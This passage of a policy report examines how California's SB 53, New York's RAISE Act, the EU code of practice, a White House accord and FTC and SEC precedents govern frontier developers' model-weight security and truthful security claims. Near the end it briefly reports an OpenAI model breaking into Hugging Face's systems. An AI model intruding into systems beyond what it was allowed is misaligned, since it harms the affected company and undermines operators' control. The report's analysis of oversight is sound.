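Both states let developers redact information in the documents they publish. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Neither law automatically gives the regulator that full version. Large developers do send officials confidential summaries every three months or on another schedule. These cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, but needn't discuss how well it protects the weights from theft. California's regulator may therefore know little more about weight security than anyone who reads the company's website, unless the state's Attorney General investigates.

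In the EU, as is usually expected, the regulator sees more than the public does. Signatories to the EU's code of practice give the AI Office an unredacted framework and a report on each model, and European confidentiality rules restrict what officials can pass on. A customer may therefore read one paragraph about weight security while an official reads the full list of attackers and measures. The customer depends on the official having the time and expertise to notice problems.

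New York could move in the same direction. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the new office can require additional reports and publications, including information after an incident. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated companies' cybersecurity for almost a decade, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That experience may matter more than the law's wording, because a regulator who has examined banks' access controls knows what to ask an AI company.

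As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced using any of these powers to check a developer's weight security. This is weak evidence that none has, since the Commission can request documents without telling the public. New York's office couldn't have used its powers, because its law isn't yet in force.

California can also learn of violations from developers' employees. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many people who guard the weights. A developer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General that it has broken SB 53, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has. A security engineer is much more likely than an official to know, for example, that a developer makes exceptions to the two-person rule in its published framework. This protection doesn't cover telling a journalist,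 so here too the state may learn of a violation without the public hearing about it.

### Washington's challenge to the state laws

The Trump administration does not want states to regulate AI development. DWT reports that an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The administration's later policy framework calls for federal law to override state rules, including those on "AI development".

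An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and neither appears to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. Congress had tried to override state AI rules before and was at an impasse over AI legislation at the end of September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Both states can also let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict.

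### The White House accord

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the accord with President Trump. They agreed to four layers of control:

- controls inside the company that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
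- an independent committee of the board that receives the results

The accord treats cybersecurity as an area in which a model might be dangerous, alongside biological and chemical threats. Companies also promise to ensure that their models don't hack into other systems. Neither the wording that Free Press Journal quotes nor Mascellino's summary of the four layers mentions model weights or their theft. An auditor could therefore meet the accord's terms without finding out who can copy the weights. A company may ask the auditor to check this, but it doesn't have to.

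The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

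Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the audit could take months or years depending on how much the auditor examines. The reported commitments also don't require publication of the findings or set a minimum level of access for the auditor. Each company sets its own "minimum" standards, so six companies could adopt six different ones.

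The accord also has no penalty for noncompliance. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The task force that oversees it has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). But the signatories wrote that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Amazon and Microsoft aren't among the six, although both run Claude in their data centres. Even if Anthropic's auditor decides to look at weight security, the accord gives that auditor no right to enter a partner's building.

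The accord could still do some good. A company that has never let an outsider examine its controls will now have to choose one to do so, and a board committee that receives a bad report will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the problems. If the company promotes the audit publicly, other laws apply to what it says.

### What happens to a company that lies

SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A false claim about weight security could break either rule. Both laws excuse good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, including those that overestimated a company's security.

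The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a large developer, would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue for one violation in California. Smaller frontier developers also have to tell the truth, but the penalty clauses in both states name only large ones.

A false promise that "not even we can read your prompts" probably falls outside these rules, because a developer reading customers' prompts isn't a catastrophic risk. Consumer-protection law covers it better. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives customers about something that matters to them, without having to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone's data leaked.

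No regulator appears to have brought such a case over confidential inference or the security of model weights. The closest precedent is probably the FTC's case against Zoom, the video-meeting company. For years, Zoom told customers that it protected meetings with end-to-end encryption, which would have kept Zoom from seeing or hearing them. Journalists reported in March 2020 that this wasn't true. That November, the FTC alleged that Zoom had kept cryptographic keys that could let it access customers' meetings. Zoom settled without a fine and agreed to stop misrepresenting its security, run a proper security programme and have an outsider assess that programme every two years.

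Zoom's claim was specific enough to disprove. A claim like "highly protected against most attackers" would be much harder to disprove, even for a regulator with the company's internal records. The FTC must also choose to bring a case. After the accord was signed, Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors in AI, and Duball notes that the list did not include the FTC.

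Securities law similarly protects investors, but a case against the software company SolarWinds shows how uncertain that protection is. Hackers had used the company's updates to get into its customers' networks, including those of US government agencies. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds, alleging that a security statement on its website misrepresented password and access controls that its staff knew were poor. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but allowed the fraud claim about that statement to continue. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

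The ruling suggests that investors or the SEC could use a developer's published security page against it. This matters more as AI developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", though Duball connects that warning with the company's chatbots, not with the theft of weights.

Private plaintiffs can't sue for penalties under either state law, but they can sue under other laws. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which one of its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Duball, the plaintiffs rely on California's computer-fraud law and cite SB 53 to argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. Although the case isn't about stolen weights, OpenAI may have to give the plaintiffs internal security records if it reaches discovery. A court, rather than OpenAI,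 would decide how much of those records the public can read.
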